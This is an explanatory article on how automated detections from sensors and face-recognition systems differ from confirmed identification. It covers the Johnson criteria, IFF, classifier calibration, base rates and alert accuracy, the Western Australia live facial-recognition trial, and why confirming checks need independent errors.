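# Automated detections and confirmed identification in security and military decisions

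## Detection, classification, identification and verification

Armed forces, police and security companies use software to search radar returns, camera images, sound recordings and photograph databases for things of concern, such as a missile, a gun or a wanted person. The software compares new data with patterns it has stored or learned from examples, and alerts an operator when the resemblance is strong enough. The alert indicates only a statistical resemblance, and the decision to fire, stop a car or arrest someone depends on further facts. Several serious errors began when an operator treated a resemblance as proof of identity.

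A typical output is a box on a drone image with the caption "launcher 0.91". The box marks a detection, meaning that something of interest is probably present. The word "launcher" is a classification, which assigns the detected thing to a category. The number is a score, and it is not a probability of being right unless someone has shown it to be one. The output shows that a patch of the image looks more like the launchers in the software's training examples than like the other categories on its list. It does not show which launcher this is, which army owns it, whether it is a plywood copy or whether the law allows an attack on it. Identification means establishing which particular person or object it is, or whose side it is on, to the standard the decision requires. Verification means testing a proposed identification against evidence that did not produce it, so running the same software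 over the same image again does not count.

*Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition (software that locates and classifies military targets in sensor data), describes the usual design, in which a prescreener picks out anomalies in the image and a classifier then discards the harmless ones and assigns the rest to categories. The report sent to the operator contains at least a position in the image, the corresponding latitude and longitude, the assigned categories and a probability estimate for each. People draw up the list of categories beforehand for a specific programme or mission, and it never covers everything that might appear. If the list contains only "tank", "truck" and "armoured personnel carrier", with no "other", the classifier will assign a combine harvester that gets past the prescreener to one of those three categories.

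### How much detail each step needs

In 1958 John Johnson, of the US Army's research laboratories at Fort Belvoir, worked out how much detail a human observer needs to detect, recognise and identify a target. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes his method. Johnson moved a target away until observers could only just detect it. He then put a pattern of bars with the same contrast at the same distance and made the bars finer until observers could only just tell them apart. His measure of detail was the number of line pairs (one dark bar and one light) that fitted across the target's smallest dimension. He did the same for telling which way the target was facing (orientation), recognising it and identifying it, with nine targets that ranged from a standing soldier to a Stalin tank. On average, detection took 1.0 line pair, orientation 1.4, recognition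 4.0 and identification 6.4.

In 1974 Johnson and Walter Lawson extended these "Johnson criteria" to thermal imagers. They added a step for classification, lowered the figure for recognition to 3.0 cycles (line pairs), and restated all the values as the number of cycles at which observers succeed half the time. An observer with 6.4 cycles across a tank therefore fails to identify it about half the time.

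Johnson did not define his steps. The US Army's night-vision laboratory later used the definitions in *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005). The table lists these definitions beside the 1974 values.

| Step | Cycles across the target for 50% success | What the observer can tell | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | Something deserves a closer look | A shape beside a road |
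| Classification | 2.5 | Its class | Tracked vehicle |
| Recognition | 3.0 | Its category within the class | Tank |
| Identification | 6.4 | Its model | T-80 |

Self and colleagues define detection more weakly than the everyday word suggests. They count a detection when the observer does something to look closer, such as changing the magnification or pointing another sensor at the spot. They do not assume that the object is of military interest, and they expect a number of false alarms before a real target.

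The cost of each further step shows up as range. Johnson and Lawson calculated the number of cycles across a target as

N = f₀h / R

where f₀ is the finest pattern that the sensor can resolve, h is the target's smallest dimension and R is the range. Take a sensor that resolves 3.2 cycles per milliradian and a target 2 metres high. At 1 kilometre the observer has 6.4 cycles, enough for identification half the time. Recognition at the same odds is possible out to about 2.1 kilometres, and detection out to 6.4. Haze and poor contrast shorten all of these, but the order stays: there is a band several kilometres deep in which an observer can know that something is there and have little idea what it is.

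The same limit applies to software. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) discusses cameras that detect birds by subtracting the background. This method works on targets a few pixels across, so the system can track a bird at ranges where nobody could identify the species from the image. The paper also describes how software can enlarge a small, blurred crop to the 224 pixels that a classifier expects, which adds no information. A precise label is therefore no sign that the image held enough detail to justify it. In aerial imagery, *From Pixels to Planes* (2024) found that effective detection of smaller aircraft requires pixels that each cover no more than 0.86 metres of ground, and that the detector had difficulty telling certain classes of aircraft apart at lower resolutions.

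The Johnson figures deserve some caution. Donohue points out that Johnson published no raw data and did not describe the backgrounds behind his targets, and that his averages conceal differences between targets, since identification took 5.0 line pairs for a half-track and 8.0 for a truck or a soldier. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call the criteria "fundamentally flawed" because they consider only the finest detail a sensor can resolve and ignore how clearly it shows everything coarser. Sandia National Laboratories' *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (2015) judges them sufficient for their time but out of step with current research, and says that differences between observers have been tested too little. These objections count against using the numbers to predict what a given crew will see on a given day, but they do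 not affect the order of the steps.

### What kind, which one, and whether to act

A single label can obscure the differences between three questions: what kind of thing was detected, which one it is (or whose), and whether anyone may lawfully act on it.

Part of the trouble is that "identification" means different things in different programmes. To a night-vision engineer, it means naming the model of a tank. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives two other uses. In a US programme on people moving on foot, a person counted as identified once the system had determined that they were carrying a large weapon rather than a length of timber or a farm tool. At the gate of a military base, identification could mean naming the person. An officer told that a target "has been identified" may therefore need to ask which meaning is intended.

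Knowing a vehicle's model does not establish who owns it, since a T-72 tank may belong to an enemy or to a NATO member. Yet under the army's definitions from about 1992, an observer who identified a vehicle had also determined its "force allegiance". Self and colleagues removed that claim in 2005 and added a warning that none of their steps confirms the allegiance of a weapon or a person.

Finding one particular vehicle, such as the car with the bombers in it, is harder still, because a classifier trained to recognize types of vehicle has no category for an individual one. A good decoy is designed to resemble a launcher, so a classifier that works properly can be expected to label it "launcher". *Interrogation as a targeting task* (Jacobs, Renshaw and colleagues, 2024) treats telling a target from a decoy as a task beyond detection, recognition and identification, whose difficulty depends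 on both the sensor and the quality of the decoy.

The sequence of steps works poorly for people. Self and colleagues list distinctions an observer may have to make, such as telling a rifle from a rake or a handgun from a mobile phone, but none of these alone makes a person a combatant. The observer has to weigh clothing, equipment and posture along with what is known about the situation, then check the result against the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may fire. Permission to fire is separate from identity, since the law of war protects an ambulance even when it certainly belongs to the enemy. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian military research project, also separates the two by making "act" its own stage after "identify".

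### Identification friend or foe

A sensor image seldom shows allegiance, so armed forces have their own aircraft and ships signal it by radio. In identification friend or foe (IFF), friendly aircraft answer a radio challenge with a code. According to *Identification Equipment*, a chapter of a US Navy training manual, an interrogator, normally working with a radar, transmits the challenge at 1,030 megahertz, and a transponder on the aircraft replies at 1,090 megahertz. The equipment times the challenge so that the reply appears on the screen close to the radar return from the same aircraft.

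How much a reply proves depends on the mode. In modes 1, 2 and 3, the crew dials a number into the transponder by hand, one of 32 in mode 1 and one of 4,096 in each of the others. Mode 3 is essentially the same as mode A of civil air traffic control, so an airliner can send such a reply as easily as a fighter can. The reply shows only that a working transponder is set to a certain number. Mode 4 is cryptographic. The challenge carries up to 32 information pulses, and the transponder's computer must use a secret key to work out the matching three-pulse reply. Someone without the key could produce a valid reply only by luck or by replaying a real one, so a valid reply is good evidence of a friend. Mode 5, a newer military mode, has stronger encryption.

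The operator still has to match the reply to the right aircraft. The manual describes a fault in which one nearby aircraft appears at several bearings at once. It also describes "fruit", which are stray replies to challenges from other interrogators. Mode 5 adds a random delay to each reply so that signals from aircraft flying close together do not overlap.

Silence is far weaker evidence. Under the manual, an aircraft that does not respond can be classified as "unknown" or "hostile", but silence alone supports only "unknown". The aircraft may be civilian or neutral, with no military transponder. It may be a friend whose transponder is broken, switched to standby or loaded with the wrong key, or whose antenna the airframe is blocking at that moment. The fault can also be on the interrogating side. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, covers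 a large exercise off the US East Coast in June 2013. The Aegis air-defence system could not come online at the start of its part because the published procedure for starting its Mode 5 interrogator was wrong.

Mode 5 includes a last safeguard called the "lethal interrogation". A crew sends it just before releasing a weapon, and a friendly transponder answers it even in standby. In the same exercise, neither Aegis nor the Patriot missile system used it adequately.

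As more friendly craft carry working transponders, a craft that does not reply is less likely to be friendly. Naval Air Systems Command's *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone* reports that the 10,000th Mode 5 transponder has been produced and that the transponders are intended for nearly every US Navy, Army and Coast Guard platform. But even if the whole fleet were equipped, the lack of a reply would not distinguish an enemy from an airliner. DOT&E accordingly describes Mode 5 as a means of identifying friendly platforms, with other techniques to be added for enemies and neutrals.

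### Track identities and positive identification

Air-defence crews record their progress in identifying a moving object by giving its track (its plotted path) one of seven standard identities. These include "assumed friend", which is defined in MIL-STD-2525D, the 2014 edition of the US standard for military map symbols.

| Identity | What it means |
|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet evaluated the track |
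| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track and could not identify it |
| Assumed friend | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin suggest a friend, without confirmation |
| Friend | It belongs to the crew's own side or an ally |
| Neutral | It neither supports nor opposes the crew's side |
| Suspect | Its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality suggest a possible enemy |
| Hostile | The crew has declared it an enemy |

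An unanswered IFF challenge can take a track from "pending" to "unknown". To relabel the track "suspect" or "hostile", the crew needs evidence that points towards an enemy, such as a take-off from an enemy airfield or emissions from an enemy radar.

The word "hostile" has a stronger meaning over the radio than on a display, where it is not in itself permission to fire. In the US forces' brevity code, "bandit" means a positively identified enemy, with no implied authority to engage, while "hostile" means an enemy that the rules of engagement allow the pilot to shoot at. A controller who reads a display identity aloud can therefore tell a pilot that he may fire when nobody has given permission.

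"Positive identification" has two meanings in US military use, neither of which requires knowing the target's name. In air defence, it means that operators identify a target by observing and analysing the target itself, whether by eye, from its electronic emissions, through IFF or by other physical means. Doctrine contrasts this with procedural identification, which relies on whether an aircraft keeps to an agreed route, height and time. In ground combat, the phrase comes from rules of engagement. The card that US land forces carried into Iraq in 2003 defined it as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target. Under that definition, a soldier who reports "positive identification" is reporting a conclusion about both what the target is and whether it is lawful to attack.

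### Matching faces

Police work usually needs a name, and face matching can propose one in two ways. One-to-one matching, which biometrics specialists call "verification", compares a face with a single record, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with the photograph in the passport. One-to-many matching, which they call "identification", compares a face with every record in a database and returns a candidate list of the most similar records in ranked order. The term "identification" overstates the result, because the top record is only the one most similar to the face in the picture. If the person in the picture is not in the database, the top record will be somebody else's.

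Verification and identification also differ as evidence. At the passport gate, the traveller has already claimed an identity by handing over a document, and the comparison tests that claim. A database search starts without a claimed identity and produces one itself, so the same search cannot also test it. A candidate list falls well short of the "reasonable certainty" standard in the rules of engagement, and an investigator needs evidence from other sources to meet it.

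### Trust in the output

Operators can rely on automated outputs too much or too little. Automation bias means following an automated output when the available evidence should have led to a different decision. Algorithm aversion means rejecting correct automated advice in favour of one's own judgement. Bryant reports that people in the Canadian experiments used an identification aid to the extent that they trusted it, but their trust did not necessarily match its reliability.

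Distance seems to affect how much soldiers rely on an automated identification aid. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), US soldiers in virtual reality used camouflage to judge whether an approaching figure was friend or enemy. A box surrounded the figure, and in some rounds a display above the box gave a changing estimate between "100% friendly" and "100% enemy". For figures in unmixed camouflage that started 75 metres away, about 18% of the soldiers' "enemy" answers were wrong with the box alone. When the estimate was also displayed, 33% or 39% were wrong, depending on its design. The researchers conclude that soldiers rely on the aid more when they cannot see well, which in this simulation was also when the estimate was least accurate. The analysis covered only 29 soldiers, the margins of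 error on these percentages overlap, and across all conditions the display made little difference to the number of mistakes.

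## What a classifier's score means and how often an alert is right

### From sensor reading to label

The soldiers in the virtual-reality experiment saw a percentage, which people naturally read as the chance that the system is right. Whether that reading is correct depends on how the software calculated the number.

A sensor produces numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the strength of a radar echo at each range. In a vehicle classifier, a neural network trained to distinguish the categories reduces these numbers to a shorter list, called features. For each category, the classifier then computes a weighted sum of the features, called a logit. A formula converts the logits into scores between 0 and 1. If the highest score exceeds the threshold, the system raises an alert and prints the name of that category.

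Face recognition follows the same steps up to the extraction of features. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software, describes the process. The software finds the face in a photograph, brings it into a standard position and reduces it to a list of features called a template. It then compares two templates and produces a similarity score. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person's.

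The system's owner chooses the threshold, and a higher one gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Grother illustrates this with a search in which the two best records score 43.1 and 42.8. The search returns nothing if the threshold is 45 but returns both records as leads if it is 42. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*, the president of the software company Corsight AI says that a shopping mall with 40 million visitors a year wants alerts only for very strong matches, while police hunting an armed murderer would also look at weaker ones.

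### Why a score is not a probability

Many classifiers convert logits into scores with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit for category i and the sum runs over all the categories. The scores are positive and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but any set of numbers put through the formula would come out that way.

Suppose a classifier with ten vehicle categories gives an image a logit of 4 for "truck" and 1 for each of the other nine. The score for "truck" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 9 × 2.72), or 0.69. If the designers divide every logit by 2 before applying the formula, the label is still "truck", but its score is 0.33. The two scores cannot both be the chance that the vehicle is a truck, and nothing in the formula shows which one is, if either.

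The usual training method also tends to make scores too high. It penalises the network by −log p, where p is the score the network gave to the right category. The penalty shrinks until p reaches 1, so training keeps raising the scores of examples the network already classifies correctly.

Face-recognition algorithms score similarity on different scales. Grother lists four algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 gave 6,803.72 and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high. An NEC algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, higher than Paravision's score, but about one in 500 pairs of different people would score as high on that algorithm, and the comparison failed. A "93% match", the phrase behind an arrest discussed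 later, therefore means little unless the reader knows which algorithm produced it and how often pairs of different people score as high.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. An investigator who has a match needs to know how likely it is that the match is wrong. The false match rate isn't enough to work that out without the base rate, which is how often the two people being compared really are the same person.

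### Calibration

A score can serve as a probability once someone has checked it against outcomes. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) states that about 80% of a detector's predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

Engineers test this by running the software on images whose contents they know, sorting the outputs into bins by score and calculating what share of each bin was right. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score in the bin. If the software is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the software is overconfident.

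Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, give the version for object detectors:

error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |s_b − π_b|

where n_b is the number of detections in bin b, n is the total, s_b is the average score in the bin and π_b is the share of its detections that were correct. Take 1,000 detections in two bins. In one bin, 600 detections have an average score of 0.90, and 480 of them (80%) are correct. In the other, 400 have an average score of 0.60, and 240 of them (60%) are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6%.

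A detector can have a low calibration error and still be poor. One that gave every detection a score of 0.30 and was right 30% of the time would have an error of zero. The measure also leaves out objects the detector missed, a weakness that *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) credits Kuzucu and colleagues with pointing out. Because it is an average over the whole image, it can also hide differences between parts of the image. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes heat maps on which detectors are generally worse calibrated at the edges than in the middle.

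The result also depends on what counts as correct. The usual test divides the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area they cover, and often requires a ratio of at least 0.5. Shifting the predicted box 2 pixels to one side gives a ratio of 0.90 if both boxes are 40 by 40 pixels, but 0.33 if they are 4 by 4, so the smaller detection counts as wrong. People in infrared drone images are often about that small, and *Correctness Metric Matters* argues that the test fails for them and gives the detector misleading training examples.

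### What happens when conditions change

Calibration holds only in conditions like those of the test. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured how much it deteriorates in two detectors for self-driving cars, one using cameras and the other using lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. They tested both on ordinary street scenes and then on the same scenes with ten kinds of simulated corruption, each at three levels of severity. They also tried isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method that uses labelled examples to learn a curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. The table gives the average calibration errors, with recalibration using a separate curve for each type of object.

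| Detector and scores | Ordinary scenes | Corrupted scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, raw | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera, recalibrated | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Lidar, raw | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Lidar, recalibrated | 1.9% | 7.1% |

The recalibrated scores were still better than the raw ones on the corrupted scenes. But their error more than doubled for the camera and nearly quadrupled for the lidar, so a figure measured in good conditions would have understated the error in bad ones. The researchers' own method, which also takes into account how closely an object resembles the training data, reduced the errors on the corrupted scenes only slightly further, to 7.2% and 6.9%.

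Calibration also depends on the detector's design. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared three families of detector in different weather and at night. YOLO detectors kept a low calibration error throughout. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 20% in clear weather to 28% in rain, and DETR's rose from 44% in clear weather to 58% at night. However, the YOLO detector in the paper's sample images performed worse at night, so a detector's scores can stay calibrated even when it finds fewer objects.

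Like bad weather, a change in the source of the images can make a classifier's scores misleading. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit classifier had a calibration error of 1.5% on data from the two image collections it was trained on and 16.2% on a third collection of digits. The scores of a classifier calibrated on one army's vehicles in one region could be similarly misleading elsewhere, but none of these experiments used military data, so their percentages should not be applied to a military sensor.

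Poor conditions can also lower the share of alerts that are right. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) added artificial fog to images of drones. The share of the ordinary detector's detections that were wrong rose with each level of fog, and from about level 4 none of its correct detections had high scores. Training with foggy images kept the share of wrong detections lower from level 2 onwards, but it still rose.

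An operator who keeps the old threshold in new conditions cannot rely on the old error rates. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two earlier studies that set thresholds on familiar images and applied them to unfamiliar ones, and concludes that neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions. In one, the detector's errors were mostly missed objects. In the other, recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the detector still placed its bounding boxes less accurately. Resetting the threshold requires labelled images from the new conditions, which a newly arrived force may not have.

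### Objects outside the list

Recalibration is also limited when the right answer is not among the classifier's categories, as when it labels the combine harvester a tank or a truck. Engineers call this the closed-set problem, and it occurs whenever a system trained on ten vehicle types has to classify an eleventh.

The softmax formula makes the problem hard to see because the scores depend only on the differences between logits. In the earlier example, "truck" had a logit of 4, the other nine categories had logits of 1, and the score for "truck" was 0.69. An unfamiliar vehicle might produce a logit of 1 for "truck" and −2 for each of the others. Every logit is three lower, which may mean that the vehicle fits all ten categories badly. But the score for "truck" is still 0.69, so the operator sees the same label and number in both cases.

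Ordinary tests do not reveal the fault if every vehicle in them belongs to one of the ten types. An "other" category helps, but developers cannot collect examples of everything that belongs in it. Some detectors score each category separately instead of making the scores add up to 1. An unfamiliar vehicle can then get low scores in all ten categories, but one that looks enough like a truck will still get a high score for that category.

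Some evidence suggests that showing the software unfamiliar objects can improve its scores. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compared recalibration methods on several collections of images. The best results for known categories under changed conditions came from methods that also used images from outside those categories, even when those images looked nothing like the familiar ones. This does not show whether a classifier would refuse to name an eleventh vehicle type. A developer would have to test that with vehicles kept out of the training data.

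### How often an alert is right

Most of a classifier's alerts can be wrong if the vehicles it is meant to detect are rare, even if it is used only on types of vehicle it was trained on and its error rates are the same in the field as in testing.

Let L mean that a vehicle is a launcher and A that the system raises an alert. The probability that both are true can be written in two ways:

P(L and A) = P(A | L) × P(L) = P(L | A) × P(A)

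Here P(A | L) is the probability of an alert given a launcher, and P(L | A) is the probability of a launcher given an alert. Dividing by P(A) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(L | A) = P(A | L) × P(L) / P(A)

Every alert comes either from a launcher or from some other vehicle, so P(A) is the sum of the two. Write d for the share of launchers that the system detects, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct, is then

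PPV = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

If 100 of 100,000 vehicles are launchers, a system that detects 95% of launchers and has a false alarm rate of 1% will raise 95 correct alerts, plus 999 false ones for the other 99,900 vehicles. About 9% of its 1,094 alerts will be right. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that the system finds 95% of launchers and clears 99% of other vehicles.

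The table keeps the same system and changes only the number of launchers among the 100,000 vehicles.

| Launchers | Expected true alerts | Expected false alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 999.9 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

In the original example, finding all 100 launchers would raise the share of right alerts only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Lowering the false alarm rate would help far more. For half the alerts to be right, that rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%, and for nine in ten to be right, to about 0.01%. The alternative is to check the alerts a second time using different evidence.

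Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose engineers calibrated the score in the drone image's caption, "launcher 0.91", on test images of which half showed launchers and half showed other vehicles. In the test, 91% of outputs with this score were right, which is odds of about 10 to 1. Since launchers and other vehicles were equally common, the score must have been about ten times as frequent among launchers as among other vehicles. In the field, where one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, the odds before looking at the image are 1 to 999. Multiplying by ten gives about 1 to 99, so the same caption is right about 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that launchers and other vehicles look the same in the field as in the test, so the error comes only from the change in how common they are.

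### Why database size matters

A face search compares one face with every record in a database, and each comparison can produce a false match. At a false match rate of one in a million, a passport gate that compares one traveller with one photograph will very rarely mistake one person for another. A search of ten million faces at the same threshold will produce about ten false matches on average. If the person is in the database and the search finds the right record, that record will be one of about eleven matches.

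Grother gives the general formula for a search for someone who is not in the database. The search returns no false match only if all N comparisons come out correctly, so the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

where FMR is the false match rate. When N × FMR is small, this is approximately N × FMR. His example is a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats at a false match rate of one in a million. The chance of a false match is 1 in 2,000 for each innocent visitor, and 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false matches. With ten million records the approximation no longer holds. The full formula gives a false match in all but about 1 search in 22,000.

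The usual remedy is a higher threshold. To limit false matches to one search in a thousand in a database of ten million, the owner would need a false match rate of one in ten billion comparisons. At the higher threshold, the system would miss more people who are in the database. Grother notes that some algorithms do not follow the formula and produce false matches at roughly the same rate whatever the size of the database. An owner therefore needs results for the particular algorithm on a database of the same size.

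A single false match rate can also conceal large differences between groups of people. Grother reports that a 2023 algorithm, at a threshold meant to give 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons, gave about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The makeup of the database also matters, because false matches are more common between people of the same group. In his example, a database holds 20,000 people from one group, whose false match rate is 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, whose rate is 1 in 10 million, with no false matches between the groups. A thousand searches for people who aren't in the database would give 200 false matches if they were from the smaller group and 8 if they were from the larger. The average over all 2,000 searches would be about one false match in ten searches, but the rate would be one in five for the smaller group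 and fewer than one in 100 for the larger.

### Investigation and identification

NIST distinguishes two ways of running a one-to-many search. In investigation mode, the system applies no threshold and returns a fixed number of candidates for a person to review. In identification mode, it returns only records that score above a threshold, and may return none. Grother illustrates this with a search whose eight best records score from 3.142 down to 0.016. Investigation mode returns all eight, while identification mode with a threshold of 3.0 returns only the first.

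In investigation mode, a search for someone who is not in the database always returns a list of the wrong people, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate for these searches at 100%. Whether anyone is wrongly accused then depends entirely on the review that follows. Identification mode can return an empty list, but a high threshold may exclude the right person when the photograph is poor. NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5% of images, the right record often came first but its score was too low to distinguish a true match from a false one, so a person had to decide.

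The algorithms have improved greatly since then. In June 2026 Grother reported searches with ten algorithms in a database of 12 million people that included a 2004 portrait of him. They ranked it first, with a high score, when given photographs taken up to 17 years later, in shadow or in full profile. A similar demonstration with algorithms from about 2023 had succeeded with the head turned by up to 60 degrees. Some photographs still gave poor results, including one for which the correct record ranked below the top 50. These searches were for one man's face, so they show what the software can do but do not give an error rate.

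Larger tests show where errors remain. In a database of 1.6 million people, a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photograph was taken in their early teens, ten years before the search. In NIST's results for 12 million police photographs, some photographs recorded as showing different people score as high as true matches. Grother attributes these scores to twins, siblings, and records that list one person under two identities. In another comparison, each algorithm had a threshold at which about 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women produced a false match. At its threshold, one algorithm produced false matches in about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women and 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

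IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest one-to-many evaluation. A high ranking helps a buyer compare products, but an investigator needs the error rates at the threshold, database size and image quality of the actual search. In Grother's summary, a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed if the photographs are good and recent enough, nobody has manipulated them and the person is in the database. An investigator with a picture of an unknown suspect usually cannot check beforehand whether that person is in the database.

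### Which denominator: the trial in Western Australia

Police in Western Australia used live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Cameras on or near marked police vehicles scanned passers-by and compared them with a list of people the police were looking for. The force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) names NEC's NeoFace M40 as the proposed algorithm and treats an alert as a line of enquiry. Officers reviewed each alert before deciding whether to approach the person.

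Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports that after three months the police had scanned 905,117 faces and received 209 alerts, 8 of them wrong. The force gave the error rate as about 0.0009% of faces scanned, but 3.8% of alerts were wrong. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final error rate as 0.00065%, again of faces scanned. The table adds first-week figures from Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

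| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, as share of faces | Wrong, as share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | More than 130,000 | 33 | 2 | About 0.0015% | 6.1% |
| First three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

Both percentages are correct. The share of faces is in effect the false alarm rate, which is the figure a passer-by needs to judge the chance of being wrongly flagged. An officer who has just received an alert needs the share of alerts that are wrong, because the million people who passed without one have no bearing on whether this person is on the list. That share is based on only nine wrong alerts, so the long-run figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.6% and 5.8%.

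A third denominator, the number of comparisons, would make the error rate look even smaller. The list held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's report on the first week. If it stayed that size, the system made about 5.5 billion comparisons during the trial, and roughly one in 600 million led to a wrong alert. Essex Police in England calculated an accuracy of "99.9997 percent" from one wrong alert in 383,356 match attempts. The same deployments produced 61 alerts, so 1.6% of alerts were wrong.

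By any of these measures the Australian system did far better than the imaginary launcher detector, although it was looking for something rarer. About one scan in 4,900 led to a correct alert, whereas one vehicle in a thousand was a launcher. The Australian system did better because its false alarm rate was about 1 in 150,000, compared with 1 in 100 in the example. Most alerts can be right even when the target is rare, if false alarms are much rarer than the target. When they are not, most alerts can be wrong. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,554 of the 2,632 alerts police received (97%) were wrong, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*.

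The share of wrong alerts can also vary between places within one trial. At the Perth Royal Show, the Western Australian system scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, about one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,200 elsewhere. If the show had the same false alarm rate as the whole trial, one or two of those 15 alerts, or around 10%, would have been wrong.

Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) quotes a critic of the trial, Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, who uses another denominator, the 122 people arrested. He argues that the error rate will be known only when the courts have dealt with them, and that it would be 50% if half were not convicted. That method would wrongly count an acquittal as a recognition error even if the system had matched the person to the right record. His objection to the comparison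 with all the faces scanned is stronger. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that none of the nine wrong alerts led to an arrest and that each ended in a conversation with the person concerned.

None of these percentages includes people on the list who walked past the cameras without setting off an alert. The police say they chose a conservative threshold to reduce wrong alerts, but such a threshold makes misses more likely. To measure misses, the force would have to add volunteers to the list, send them past the cameras and count how many the system failed to recognise.

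## How a detection is confirmed

A detector whose alerts are mostly wrong can still be useful if someone checks each alert against other evidence before acting on it. The check helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the detector.

### Combining two pieces of evidence

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears when an identification is true divided by how often it appears when the identification is false. The imaginary launcher detector raised an alert for 95% of launchers and 1% of other vehicles, so its alerts have a likelihood ratio of 95. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the probability that the identification is true.

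With odds in place of probabilities, Bayes' theorem becomes a multiplication:

odds after both checks = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂

where LR₁ and LR₂ are the likelihood ratios of the two checks. One vehicle in a thousand was a launcher, which is odds of 1 to 999. An alert raises them to 95 to 999, which is the 9% of the earlier example. Suppose an analyst then examines every alert with a second sensor, and this check passes 90% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles. Its likelihood ratio is 18. The odds rise to 1,710 to 999, so about 63% of the surviving alerts are right.

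This multiplication is valid only if the two checks make their errors independently. For vehicles that are not launchers, that means

P(second check passes | first check alerts) = P(second check passes)

and the same must hold among launchers. The two checks will still agree often, because both respond to launchers, but a harmless vehicle that fools one must be no more likely than any other to fool the second. If the second check has the same weaknesses as the detector and passes half of the false alerts, its likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 1.8.

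| Second check | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Independent errors, passes 5% of false alerts | 85.5 | 50 | 63% |
| Shared weaknesses, passes 50% of false alerts | 85.5 | 499.5 | 15% |
| Same software run again on the same image | 95 | 999 | 9% |

A manufacturer could measure the 5% figure correctly and still mislead a buyer. A test on ordinary traffic measures how often the second check passes buses and vans, but in use the check receives only vehicles that the detector has already flagged as launchers. Suppose 47% of the false alerts come from decoys and other objects that always fool both sensors, and the check passes 5% of the rest. About half of the false alerts then survive. Even if the check rejected every false alert except those from objects that always fool both sensors, only about 15% of the surviving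 alerts would be correct. The useful test therefore runs the second check on the detector's own false alerts.

### Shared sources and old information

Two checks often share weaknesses because they share a source. A second program that analyses the same photograph may be misled by the same shadow or plywood decoy. A second camera at another angle may show that the shadow is only a shadow but still not expose the decoy, while a thermal camera might expose a decoy that has no warm engine. Databases can also share a source, which is harder to notice. If two of them list a building as a barracks because of the same old report, an analyst who consults both has only one piece of evidence.

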